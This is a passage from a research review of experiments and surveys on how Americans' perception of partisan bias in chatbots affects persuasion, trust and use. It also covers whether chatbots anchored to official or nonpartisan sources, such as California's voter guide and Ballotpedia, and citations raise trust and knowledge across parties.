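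Participants differed only in the screen they saw before the conversation. A quarter saw a blank waiting page, and a quarter read a general caution that no AI system is perfectly neutral. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The warning mentioned progressive websites and the mainstream media to Republicans, and cable news and X to Democrats. For half of these people, it also included a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and described his politics. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both versions were accurate, so a critic can use true facts to make Altman look hostile to either party.

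Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points among people who saw the blank page and 0.86 points among those who saw the longest warning, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share who completely reversed their view was 34.4% with the blank page and 22.1% with the longest warning. The warning about training data alone cut persuasion by 23%, so the details about Altman may have added nothing. Everyone talked to the same model under the same instructions and was randomly assigned a screen, so the warnings must have caused these reductions in persuasion.

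The general caution to treat ChatGPT's answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" had little effect. People who read it ended up within 0.03 points of those who saw the blank page. Apparently a disclaimer about mistakes doesn't make a chatbot less persuasive unless people are also told that the mistakes favour the other side.

The partisan warnings worked on both Democrats and Republicans. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, so they may have learned less from one. The measured effect was larger among Democrats, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Reactions were similar regardless of how partisan people were or whether they trusted AI.

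The warnings didn't make people lose interest in the conversation. To study how they behaved, DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model compare transcripts two at a time and say in which one the person argued more. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model, the kind of formula that can rank chess players from their wins and losses, then turned the results into scores. If two transcripts have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that the judge picks the one with score *a* is

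> 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

People who had read the longest warning wrote more and argued more, but they were not measurably more dismissive.

People who read the warnings seem to have been defending a side more than weighing a source. If a Republican who supports rent control has just read that ChatGPT leans left, ChatGPT's argument against rent control should be especially convincing, because it contradicts ChatGPT's supposed side. Yet the warnings also weakened persuasion among people like this, whose misconception ran against their party's usual position.

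The longest warning also reduced people's willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions by 0.20 standard deviations, and their trust in chatbots to give reliable information by 0.10. The average person who read the warning was about as willing as someone at the 42nd percentile of those who saw the blank page, and about as trusting as someone at the 46th. The effect on belief was 0.22 standard deviations, slightly larger than the effect on willingness and about twice the effect on trust.

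Politicians already issue warnings of this kind. Vice President JD Vance says the people building AI will push their politics into every answer, according to Molloy (2026) in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, an opinion piece that harshly criticizes the charge. A supporter who hears this warning for months from a leader they trust might discount a chatbot more heavily than someone who read one screen of text in a survey. The experiment covered only a single short conversation, so it can't show whether this happens.

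### Chatbots that search partisan outlets

The results in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, by He, Horne and Nevo, are more encouraging for chatbots. The 705 American participants used chatbots that really were slanted. The researchers built a liberal chatbot and a conservative one from the same model, GPT-5.1. The liberal one could search only left-leaning outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the conservative one only right-leaning outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. The researchers also instructed each one to reflect its side's principles. Participants saw examples of a chatbot's outlets before they used it, but weren't told it was liberal or conservative.

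In the main experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then asked one bot about four headlines and the other bot about the rest, and rated each headline again. Every answer opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and most cited at least three sources, including a fact-checker such as Snopes where possible. Another 293 people did the same task but chose one bot and used it throughout.

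| Headline | Bot's verdict | Average change in trust, assigned bots | Average change in trust, chosen bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The bot's politics made little difference to any of this. Trust rose slightly more when a bot from the person's own side correctly confirmed a true headline than when the opposing bot did, but He and colleagues describe the difference as negligible.

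True headlines that favoured the other party were an exception. Trust in them rose less if people saw the bot as very far from their own politics than if they saw it as moderately far. In the researchers' regression, each additional point of political distance between the person and the bot, on a seven-point scale, changed the gain in trust by roughly

> 0.10 − 0.05 × (distance between the person and the headline)

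When a headline matched the reader's politics, a bot was therefore slightly more convincing the further its politics were from the reader's, by a tenth of a point for each step. When the headline was four points from the reader's politics, each step made the bot less convincing by the same amount. A conservative would find the left bot more convincing when it confirmed good news about Republicans and less convincing when it confirmed good news about Democrats, which is a sensible way to treat a source they consider partisan.

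But the evidence for this pattern is weak. The extra credit on friendly headlines disappeared when the researchers compared groups directly, and neither effect appeared for false headlines or among people who had chosen their bot. People also rated the distance themselves, so the exception is a correlation, but the comparison between the two bots is causal because headlines were assigned to the bots at random.

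The bots' errors also affected trust: when a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the bot was correct. The right-leaning bot labelled 80 to 86% of true headlines correctly, and the left-leaning bot 88 to 91%. A bot that got 90 of 100 true headlines right and called the other 10 false would raise trust in them by 0.74 points on average. With 83 right and 17 wrong, the gain would be 0.61. A modest loss of accuracy could therefore harm people more than using a bot whose politics differ from their own.

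### Why the experiments disagree

| | DiGiuseppe and Robison | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How people learned of the bias | A warning that the chatbot leaned against their side | A list of news outlets, and the answers themselves |
| What they discussed | Their own opinion on economic policy | A recent headline |
| What the chatbot offered | Arguments, with no instruction to cite sources | A verdict, with links to sources |
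| What the researchers compared | Warning against no warning | Left bot against right bot |
| Effect of a hostile leaning | 28% less persuasion | Almost none, except on some true headlines |

The task probably explains much of the difference. Few people have argued for a headline they have just seen, so they lose nothing by changing their rating. Someone who has told a researcher that trade deficits destroy jobs has a position to defend, and the warning gives them a reason to defend it. The links may also have mattered, because a doubtful reader could see that Reuters or Snopes agreed with the bot.

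Everyone in the headline experiment used two slanted bots and no neutral one. If the lists of outlets made people a little suspicious of both bots, comparing the two would not reveal it.

It may also matter whether people notice a slant themselves or hear someone allege it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans divided a city's spare funds among four services, with advice from a chatbot that might secretly lean left or right. Democrats who used the conservative bot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average, and Republicans who used the liberal bot cut public safety's by 6.6. People who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as people who didn't. But the people who noticed weren't a random group, and the model, GPT-3.5, is old.

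Asking a chatbot for the unemployment rate is more like checking a headline than debating rent control, which suggests that perceived bias would do little harm to an answer anchored to official records in an ordinary lookup. It could do more harm if the user has just claimed that the economy is collapsing and the official figure contradicts them.

### When people know it is Grok

Users of X, Elon Musk's social network, can ask for a fact-check of a post by tagging a chatbot in a reply, such as Musk's own Grok or the AI search engine Perplexity. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tested the effect of fact-checks from these two bots on 1,592 Americans. The checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But naming Grok as the source led Republicans and Democrats to respond differently to a check, while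 naming Perplexity did not.

The reason may be that Grok has a politically prominent owner and Perplexity does not. The result also shows that a chatbot's name can act as a source cue even when the text stays the same, and outside a laboratory people nearly always know which chatbot they are using. A government statistic might therefore divide the parties more when Grok reports it than when Perplexity does, although the experiment tested checks of social media posts, not official figures.

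### What people say they would use

Only one finding about future use is clearly causal, and it concerns what people say they would do rather than what they actually do. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning made participants less willing to have ChatGPT challenge their opinions again, but participants answered minutes after reading the warning, and the question covered only that kind of use.

Surveys show modest differences between Democrats and Republicans in plans to use chatbots for politics. In the May 2026 poll that Caucus AI describes, 60% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 68% of independents said they were very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates that year. EMI Research Solutions' *Who Knows Generative AI?* reports that familiarity with ChatGPT was almost identical, at 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans, though people can be familiar with a product without using it.

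Democrats and Republicans have begun to diverge in their attitudes to the AI industry. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful gap between the parties. In a later Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Republicans see more left-wing slant in chatbots' answers than Democrats do, yet more of them say they are warming to AI. We would expect the opposite if perceived slant drove general attitudes to AI.

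About half of American adults don't use chatbots. Pew offered them five possible reasons, and six in ten said lack of interest was a major one. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Political bias was not among the options, though some may have thought of it as a kind of inaccuracy.

It is also unclear whether people want a chatbot that agrees with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared a standard chatbot with a more flattering version, and participants, if anything, liked the flattering one less. Similarly, Westwood and his coauthors found that instructing a model to be neutral made Republicans modestly more interested in using it.

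### What people choose when a study offers two bots

In He and colleagues' second experiment, people's choices were much more partisan than those survey answers. The 293 participants saw the lists of outlets and picked a bot before using either. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right bot. More than a third of conservatives chose the left bot, as did 75.4% of moderates.

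The moderates' choice suggests that people considered more than political agreement. Moderates may have thought The Guardian more reliable than Breitbart, or just known it better. Compared with moderates, conservatives were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose the right-leaning bot, and liberals were about 13 points more likely to choose the left-leaning one.

The chatbot study probably exaggerated sorting by ideology, because it offered two partisan bots and nothing in between, and each participant's choice applied to all eight headlines. Choices were far less partisan on Gallup and the Knight Foundation's news platform, where people picked one article at a time and could choose neutral sources. Everyone in the chatbot study also saw the same options, so the results show how choices differ with ideology but not how much perceived bias caused the difference. To measure that, the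 study would have needed a random half of the participants to choose without seeing the outlets.

People who chose a friendly bot were still influenced by unwelcome corrections. Correct verdicts changed their trust at least as much as when the researchers assigned the bots. Martel and Rand found something similar with human fact-checkers. People who distrusted the fact-checkers heeded their warnings but were less likely to choose to see them.

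Conservatives in this second experiment still ended up trusting true headlines somewhat less than liberals did. He and colleagues suggest citations to Snopes and similar sites may be partly responsible, because many conservatives distrust them. If so, even a right-leaning bot can lose some credibility by citing an institutional source its users dislike, and an anchored system could face the same problem.

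### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

Renault and colleagues also collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. The makeup of X's user base doesn't fully explain this difference, since a mostly Republican user base would have produced mostly Republican requests to both bots.

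Republicans and Democrats don't seem to choose between bots based on the content of their answers. Free Systems reports that Grok had the most left-leaning score in the later round of blind ratings. On X, both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Republicans may therefore choose Grok for its owner and reputation rather than its answers, but these records of behaviour can't show why anyone picked a particular bot.

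The choice of chatbot can affect the answer. Among posts that both Grok and Perplexity had rated, their verdicts agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the post true and the other rated it false. At that rate, a Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity about the same post would get opposite verdicts about one time in seven. Opposite verdicts may be less common for ordinary posts, because people might be more likely to consult both bots about a claim that is hard to settle.

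Partisan bias may not be the cause of those disagreements. On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Grok's replies on X matched the humans' ratings 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's matched them 57.7% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with the humans more often, at a rate not significantly different from the agreement among the humans.

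Two chatbots can differ much more on questions of preference. Researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor, forced two models to name one candidate in each of almost 500 races in the 2026 midterms. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to the Ukrainian news report *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused to choose. The same report cites a Pew finding that 8% of Americans use chatbots for information about the elections, which means few people would have received such advice even if the apps had given it.

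Convenience may matter more than politics to many X users. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a study in which Zhou and Hou projected participation in X's Community Notes without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. This suggests some users switched to Grok, the quicker option, though other changes at X could have contributed.

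X is also a poor guide to the whole country. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT and 24% Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*. Ipsos (2026) asked in early March about use in the past week and found 5% for Grok and 2% for Perplexity. If Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 45% of adults, and every Grok user were among them, only about 18% of that group would use Grok. Conservative companies have also built alternatives such as Gab AI and Truth Search, which Brookings describes as attempts to counter liberal bias in mainstream chatbots, but their existence doesn't show that Republicans will use them.

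### The ChatGPT boycott

The most visible political boycott of a chatbot so far came from the left. QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, began in January 2026 and grew quickly after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 28 February, just after its rival Anthropic had declined one. The campaign's counts are hard to interpret. It claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, but an earlier claim of 1.5 million people included anyone who had shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*.

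Better figures come from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that on the day of the announcement Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, but doesn't say how many people did so. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, yet the number was only 2% lower than in the previous week, so much of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend lull. Visits to the website fell more, by 17% from the previous week. By Monday, the app's daily users worldwide were rising again.

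Claude rose from 124th on 28 January to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store that Saturday. Most of the rise had happened by 22 February, before OpenAI announced its deal, although the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) links it to the boycott. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

The research group Epoch AI looked for a longer-lasting change in three surveys of American adults. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% on 3–5 March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The increase was barely statistically significant and would not have been if Epoch had corrected for testing ten services. The first survey also took place after the boycott had taken off, so it can't serve as a baseline. Because Epoch tested only for increases, its analysis can't show whether ChatGPT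 lost users.

People can start using Claude without leaving ChatGPT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, found that they commonly kept two or three chatbots and used them for different tasks. That makes switching easy, but it also makes new downloads of one app weak evidence that people are abandoning another.

None of these figures separates Democrats from Republicans. A company's political decisions can evidently make some people delete its app, at least for a weekend. But the boycotters were objecting to a military contract, not to slanted answers, so citing official records more carefully would not have addressed their complaint.

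## What happens when a chatbot is restricted to official or nonpartisan sources?

People tend to rate chatbots restricted to official or nonpartisan sources as trustworthy, and they answer detailed questions more accurately with one than by reading the official document themselves. But no published experiment seems to show that the restriction causes this trust, or that Republicans respond to it as favorably as Democrats do. The closest tests are three experiments with American voters during the 2024 election campaign, and two from the same year on whether citations make people trust an AI answer. All five took place while Joe Biden was president and Democrats trusted federal agencies more than Republicans did, so the results by party might be different now.

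### A voter guide built on Ballotpedia

Ballotpedia, a nonprofit online encyclopedia of American politics, is nonpartisan but not official, because its own staff write its summaries of races. During the 2024 campaign, a team that included Stanford University researchers built a chatbot that answers from Ballotpedia's data. They tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, comparing those who used it with those who used whatever source of election information they preferred.

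Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the chatbot rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party than the comparison group did, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences.

These ratings are better than we would expect from AP-NORC's polling on chatbots. Perhaps Ballotpedia's data made this chatbot better than others. Or perhaps people think poorly of chatbots in general but well of one that has just helped them. The researchers would have needed a group that used the same chatbot without the restriction to separate these explanations.

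The difference in hostility is also hard to interpret because some members of the comparison group probably turned to partisan news, which may have made them more hostile. The chatbot may have softened its users' feelings only by keeping them away from such news for a while.

Stanford Impact Labs doesn't give the ratings by party. Enthusiastic Democrats and doubtful Republicans could produce an average rating of "trustworthy", so the result is weak evidence about whether a nonpartisan source can close the partisan gap in trust. The team also had some interest in a good result, since one member runs Ballotpedia's technology operations. However, the researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data.

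*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports that a substantial share of US adults in a national survey were open to using AI for voter information, though many worried about accuracy and bias. That openness may not extend to advice on choosing a candidate, which most people in Verasight's poll did not want from a chatbot.

### BallotBot and California's official voter guide

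California's Secretary of State publishes a guide to the measures on each statewide ballot. The 2024 edition ran to 144 pages, with four or five pages on each measure. The guide includes a summary by the state's attorney general and an impartial analysis. Unusually for an official record, it also includes openly one-sided arguments and rebuttals written by supporters and opponents.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) built a chatbot of the same name that retrieves only from this guide. They made one version for each of three ballot measures, which proposed raising the minimum wage to $18, letting cities expand rent control, and toughening penalties for some drug and theft crimes. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 1,463 California voters to use either BallotBot or the guide as a web page. Everyone then took a five-question quiz on one measure, with the chatbot or guide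 still open beside it, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer.

The two groups did about equally well on basic questions, which the first page or two of the guide answered. In-depth questions required people to read further. One asked what fraction of Californians live in places that already have rent control. People with the guide got 76% of the in-depth questions right and people with BallotBot got 89%, an 18% improvement. BallotBot users were also about 7 seconds faster per in-depth question but 5.5 seconds slower on basic ones, presumably because typing a question takes longer than glancing at the top of a page.

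BallotBot users were about half as likely as the other group to be highly confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question. This may be because they gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, since average confidence was no different between the groups.

The chatbot also seems to have made people more curious. Before the quiz, participants wrote down questions that would help them decide how to vote. When they later had a chance to look up the answers without pay, those with BallotBot spent 80% longer doing so, which could mean they were more interested or just that chatting takes time. A clearer sign of curiosity is that BallotBot users were 73% more likely to click through to the tool for another ballot measure at the end of the survey. Because nobody paid them to click, this is some of the better evidence on whether people will choose to use an anchored chatbot, though it doesn't show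 that they would use one regularly.

The gain in knowledge was gone about a week later, when 1,169 of the participants took a similar quiz without the chatbot or guide and the two groups scored the same. People who had opened BallotBot more often in the meantime did better, but they had chosen to, so they may already have been more interested voters. After the election, Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted.

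Chatbots that explain parties' positions have produced similar results. Macdonald (2026) quotes the political scientist Semra Sevi, who found that such a chatbot improved people's understanding of those positions by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on others, with little effect on voting intentions. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), which appears to describe the same project, reports that the chatbot used retrieval to supply the positions and that people's opinions of the parties did not change. A chatbot can evidently inform voters without steering them, which should reassure people who fear that a public body's chatbot would become a campaign tool.

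BallotBot's good results are weaker evidence about trust than they might seem. Both groups had the same official content, one through a chatbot and the other on a web page, so the experiment can't show how people would have reacted to another source. A Republican who distrusts California's state government, for instance, would have had equal reason to distrust both versions.

The quiz also measured whether people could find what the guide said, which doesn't show that they believed it. Someone who thinks the state's estimate of a measure's cost is wrong can still earn 20 cents by repeating it.

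Only 17% of the sample were Republicans, about 245 people across the two groups, compared with 54% who were Democrats. By a rough calculation from the spread of the quiz scores, BallotBot's benefits to Republicans and Democrats would have had to differ by about 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Participants were also well-educated volunteers from the survey website Prolific, so the results may not apply to people who find official documents hardest to read.

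The researchers asked participants how much money they would want for answering another question. Among people who had seen their quiz scores, those who started out knowing little asked for 14% less if they had BallotBot, while better-informed people asked for about the same with or without it. This hints that an anchored chatbot may be most useful to voters who would not otherwise open the guide.

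### ElectionBot and election rumours

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave a chatbot called ElectionBot the harder task of weakening beliefs that already divide the parties. ElectionBot prebunks election rumours by giving people the facts before they read the false claims.

ElectionBot was only partly anchored to official sources. Its main material was a set of articles that GPT-4o had written to rebut particular rumours. It also had facts about election security, mostly from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal agency that helps states protect their election systems, and it could draw on the model's general knowledge.

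Three AI agents ran each conversation. One read the participant's message and classified it as an answer, a question, an objection or an attempt to misuse the chatbot. Another kept track of the script and decided whether to ask again or move on. The third wrote the reply. This kept the conversations fairly similar, so participants received roughly the same facts however much they argued.

The experiment ran from 24 October to 4 November 2024 with 5,432 registered voters. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an article with the same content. A randomly assigned control group instead got AI-written material about making a voting plan and the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted rumours, either about non-citizens swinging the vote in Arizona and Nevada or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter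 rolls. Afterwards, they rated their agreement with the rumours and their confidence in the national vote count, each from 0 to 10. Between 11 and 15 November, after Donald Trump had won, 4,385 of them answered again.

The table shows average ratings before the experiment and the effect of the prebunking compared with the control material ("n.s." means not statistically significant).

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All |
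|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours at the start | 2.5 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Immediate effect on belief | −0.29 | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| Effect on belief after the election | −0.07 (n.s.) | −0.35 | −0.19 (n.s.) | −0.20 |
| Confidence in the national count at the start | 8.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Immediate effect on confidence | +0.11 (n.s.) | +0.14 (n.s.) | +0.25 | +0.16 |
| Effect on confidence after the election | +0.09 (n.s.) | +0.07 (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) | +0.08 (n.s.) |

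Republicans learned as much as Democrats, which is encouraging for anchoring answers to official records. But both parties moved by the same small amount, so the gap of about 4.5 points between them hardly changed. The chatbot's effect on confidence was larger among Republicans, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

More than half of the immediate effect on belief came from protecting people against the articles that promoted the rumours, rather than from reducing the belief they already had. After reading those articles, the control group believed the rumours 0.19 points more than before, while the prebunked group believed them 0.13 points less. Prebunking also reduced belief in the rumours about the other topic by almost half a point, even though participants had not been shown a rebuttal of them. But it did not measurably raise people's confidence in the count of their own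 ballots or in their own counties.

By the follow-up, the election result had overwhelmed the prebunking's effect on confidence. Once their candidate had won, Republicans' confidence rose by roughly a point relative to that of other voters, about four times as much as the prebunking had raised it. Political scientists call this the winner effect, and it resembles the way trust in federal agencies shifts with the party that holds the presidency. It suggests that a chatbot's explanation of the vote count affects confidence much less than the news of who won. Belief in the rumours was steadier, and some of the prebunking's effect on it remained among voters as a whole, though the experiment was too small to support firm conclusions about each party separately.

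The article seemed to work about as well as the chatbot. Only 624 people were in the article group, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no sign that conversation is essential. The effect probably came mostly from the facts themselves. Some of those facts came from a federal agency, but the experiment can't show how much that mattered because nobody received the same facts attributed to another source.

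An earlier study by the same team tested only articles. Caltech reports that among more than 4,000 registered voters, AI-written prebunks protected confidence in elections from the rumours participants read. It also reports that the effect held across party lines and that prebunks written entirely by AI worked as well as those that had received human feedback. The researchers are now working with state officials on chatbots that answer from each state's laws and procedures, which would be much closer to anchoring as defined here.

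### Does a citation make people trust an answer?

The three voter experiments tested the source only as part of a whole system. Experiments on citations are narrower, but they can better isolate the source's effect because researchers can keep the answer the same and change only the links beside it.

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Some saw no citations, some one and some five. Some of those shown citations got random links taken from searches for other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon could carry a link about cooking.

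Trust averaged 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to matter. When the researchers separated valid links from random ones and allowed for demographic differences, the result was approximately

> trust = baseline + 0.39 × (has a citation) − 0.27 × (the citation is random)

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if not. A valid citation therefore added about 0.39 points, and a random one still added about 0.12, or nearly a third as much, despite having nothing to do with the answer.

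The effect is probably less certain than the researchers' statistics imply. Their analysis treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, but every participant gave around ten, and someone who rates one answer generously tends to rate the others generously too. Trust was also high to begin with, which left little room for citations to raise it.

How the citations looked matters more for anchoring. Each appeared as a small number, and readers had to hold the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about one in ten. For the rest, they knew that the answer had a source but not whether it was the Bureau of Labor Statistics or a partisan blog.

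People who checked a link trusted the answer less, but this may be because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without a citation, so random citations seem to raise trust only when people don't check them.

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people chosen to represent the US adult population. They showed participants answers that Google's AI had written to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, how often adults need vaccines and what government policies fight inflation. Some participants saw the answers with references and others without. They rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and similar qualities, and said how willing they were to share it with a friend.

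In this experiment, references raised both trust and willingness to share, and invalid references raised them as much as valid ones did. This is a concern because Amani and colleagues found that the citation beside a chatbot's claim supports it less than half the time. A company that carefully anchors its answers may therefore earn no more trust, at least at first, than one that adds broken links.

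Ding and colleagues found a penalty for bad links, while Li and Aral found none. This may be because a random link from a stranger's question is easy to spot once someone looks, whereas an invented reference can look plausible.

In Li and Aral's experiment, citations raised trust in answers about inflation policy, police oversight and whether AI will replace jobs, but had no clear effect on answers about vaccines, climate change, immigration, taxes, healthcare or gun control. Results for single questions are less precise than the overall result, so citations may have had effects on some of these topics that were too small to detect. Still, they didn't measurably raise trust in the answer about adult vaccines, even though an agency publishes a direct answer to that question.

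Source information can sometimes help people judge an answer's quality. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers, one objectively better than the other, and asked which was more trustworthy. People picked the better answer more often when they could see an explanation, such as where the information came from. They also favoured answers that were clear, practical and consistent with what they already knew. But it is easier to notice that an answer has weaker support when it appears beside another, and chatbot users normally see only one.

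*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* tested source labels on nutrition advice with 828 people, who frequently overlooked the labels. Even when people noticed them, the labels rarely changed their ratings. Diet is a less partisan subject than unemployment or vote counts, so source labels might attract more attention on political topics. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that naming a government agency in a footnote will win over or drive away many readers.

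### Do citations work as well on Republicans?

Li and Aral found that references raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. This fits the prediction that citing institutional sources will raise trust less among people who distrust those sources. However, the researchers didn't vary who published the references, so Republicans could have been reacting to particular sources, to news websites in general or just to the presence of links.

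Republicans trusted the AI answers more than Democrats did overall, and citations may have raised trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. If so, they would have narrowed the gap in trust between the parties.

Liberals in Ding and colleagues' experiment were more likely than conservatives to check the links, though the two groups' trust in the answers did not measurably differ. People who care more about sources may both check them more and gain more from seeing them. Only 59 participants were conservative, so this is tentative.

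The same experiment by Li and Aral offers weak evidence against the machine heuristic. On average, participants who believed AI had written a text trusted it less than participants who saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. One of the researchers' checks cast doubt on this result, but not on the effect on willingness to share.

### The designs side by side

| Experiment | Source of the answers | Comparison | Political mix | What it measured | Result |
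|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Impact Labs | Ballotpedia (nonpartisan, not official) | People's own preferred sources | Eligible voters in California and Texas; no results by party in the summary | Ratings, voting intentions, hostility | Rated trustworthy and unbiased; stronger intention to vote, less hostility |
| Ash and colleagues | California's official voter guide | The same guide as a web page | 54% Democrats, 17% Republicans | Quiz scores, confidence, interest, voting | 18% better on in-depth questions; no lasting gain |
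| Linegar and colleagues | AI-written rebuttals, federal election-security facts and the model's own knowledge | AI-written material on other voting topics | 39% Democrats, 28% independents, 33% Republicans | Belief in rumours, confidence in the count | Small, similar effects on belief in each party; gain in confidence faded |
| Ding and colleagues | ChatGPT, with links added afterwards | No links, or random links | 56% liberals, 22% moderates, 19% conservatives | Trust in each answer | Links raised trust; random links raised it less |
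| Li and Aral | Google's AI answers | The same answers without references, or with invalid ones | Representative of US adults | Trust, willingness to share | References raised trust, valid or not, and more so for Democrats |

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI answer credited to a government agency, a nonpartisan organisation or nobody, and then reported the results by party. The voter experiments used restricted or partly restricted sources but did not vary them. The citation experiments changed the links but did not compare one publisher with another. He and colleagues varied which outlets their chatbots could search, but both of their lists were partisan.

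Without that experiment, we can't say whether Ballotpedia would do better than an official record. No president can dismiss a nonpartisan organisation's staff, so trust in it should be less likely to reverse after an election. But it has no legal authority over the facts it reports, and a reader who has never heard of it has little reason to believe it over an agency. Trust in it may also last only until a prominent politician attacks it.

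### Chatbots now in use or on trial

Several organisations have built chatbots of this kind without waiting for evidence of their effects. The University of Maryland developed VIOLETS, an election chatbot that answers only from official sources from Maryland's election authorities. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that has researched politicians for more than 30 years, offers a chatbot that draws on its own database (described in Vote Smart's *Civic Sage*). The two chatbots resemble the official and nonpartisan versions that a good experiment would compare, but they cover different questions.

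State and local sources have a practical advantage for questions about voting. Registration deadlines and polling places vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and States United's *AI and Elections* warns that an ordinary chatbot may give a voter the rule for the wrong state or year. State and local sources may also earn more trust, as the state videos did compared with the federal one in the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues.

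The University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot for discussing ballot measures. Its developers are still comparing three styles of conversation with tools without a chatbot to see which helps people understand a measure's trade-offs and justify their position.

The team behind the Ballotpedia guide is preparing a test of VoteMate, a nonprofit's AI assistant that works alongside a voter's ballot. It combines Ballotpedia, data from the voting organisation Democracy Works, and Congress.gov, the official record of federal legislation. The researchers plan to compare VoteMate with the tools voters already use and audit it against leading AI models on accuracy, neutrality and which kinds of election questions each will answer. Because VoteMate mixes official and nonpartisan sources, a good result would support restricting a chatbot to vetted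 material but wouldn't show which kind of source voters trusted.

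## Do chatbots in practice rely on official sources?

Chatbots mostly rely on official sources for routine questions about voting. In a June 2026 test of six leading models, 60% of the sources they cited for such questions were government websites. For disputed claims, such as whether non-citizens are voting, the models relied much more on news media. Citing more government sources didn't reliably make a model more accurate, and in a separate test, many answers never mentioned the state website where a voter could check them.

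### Routine questions about voting

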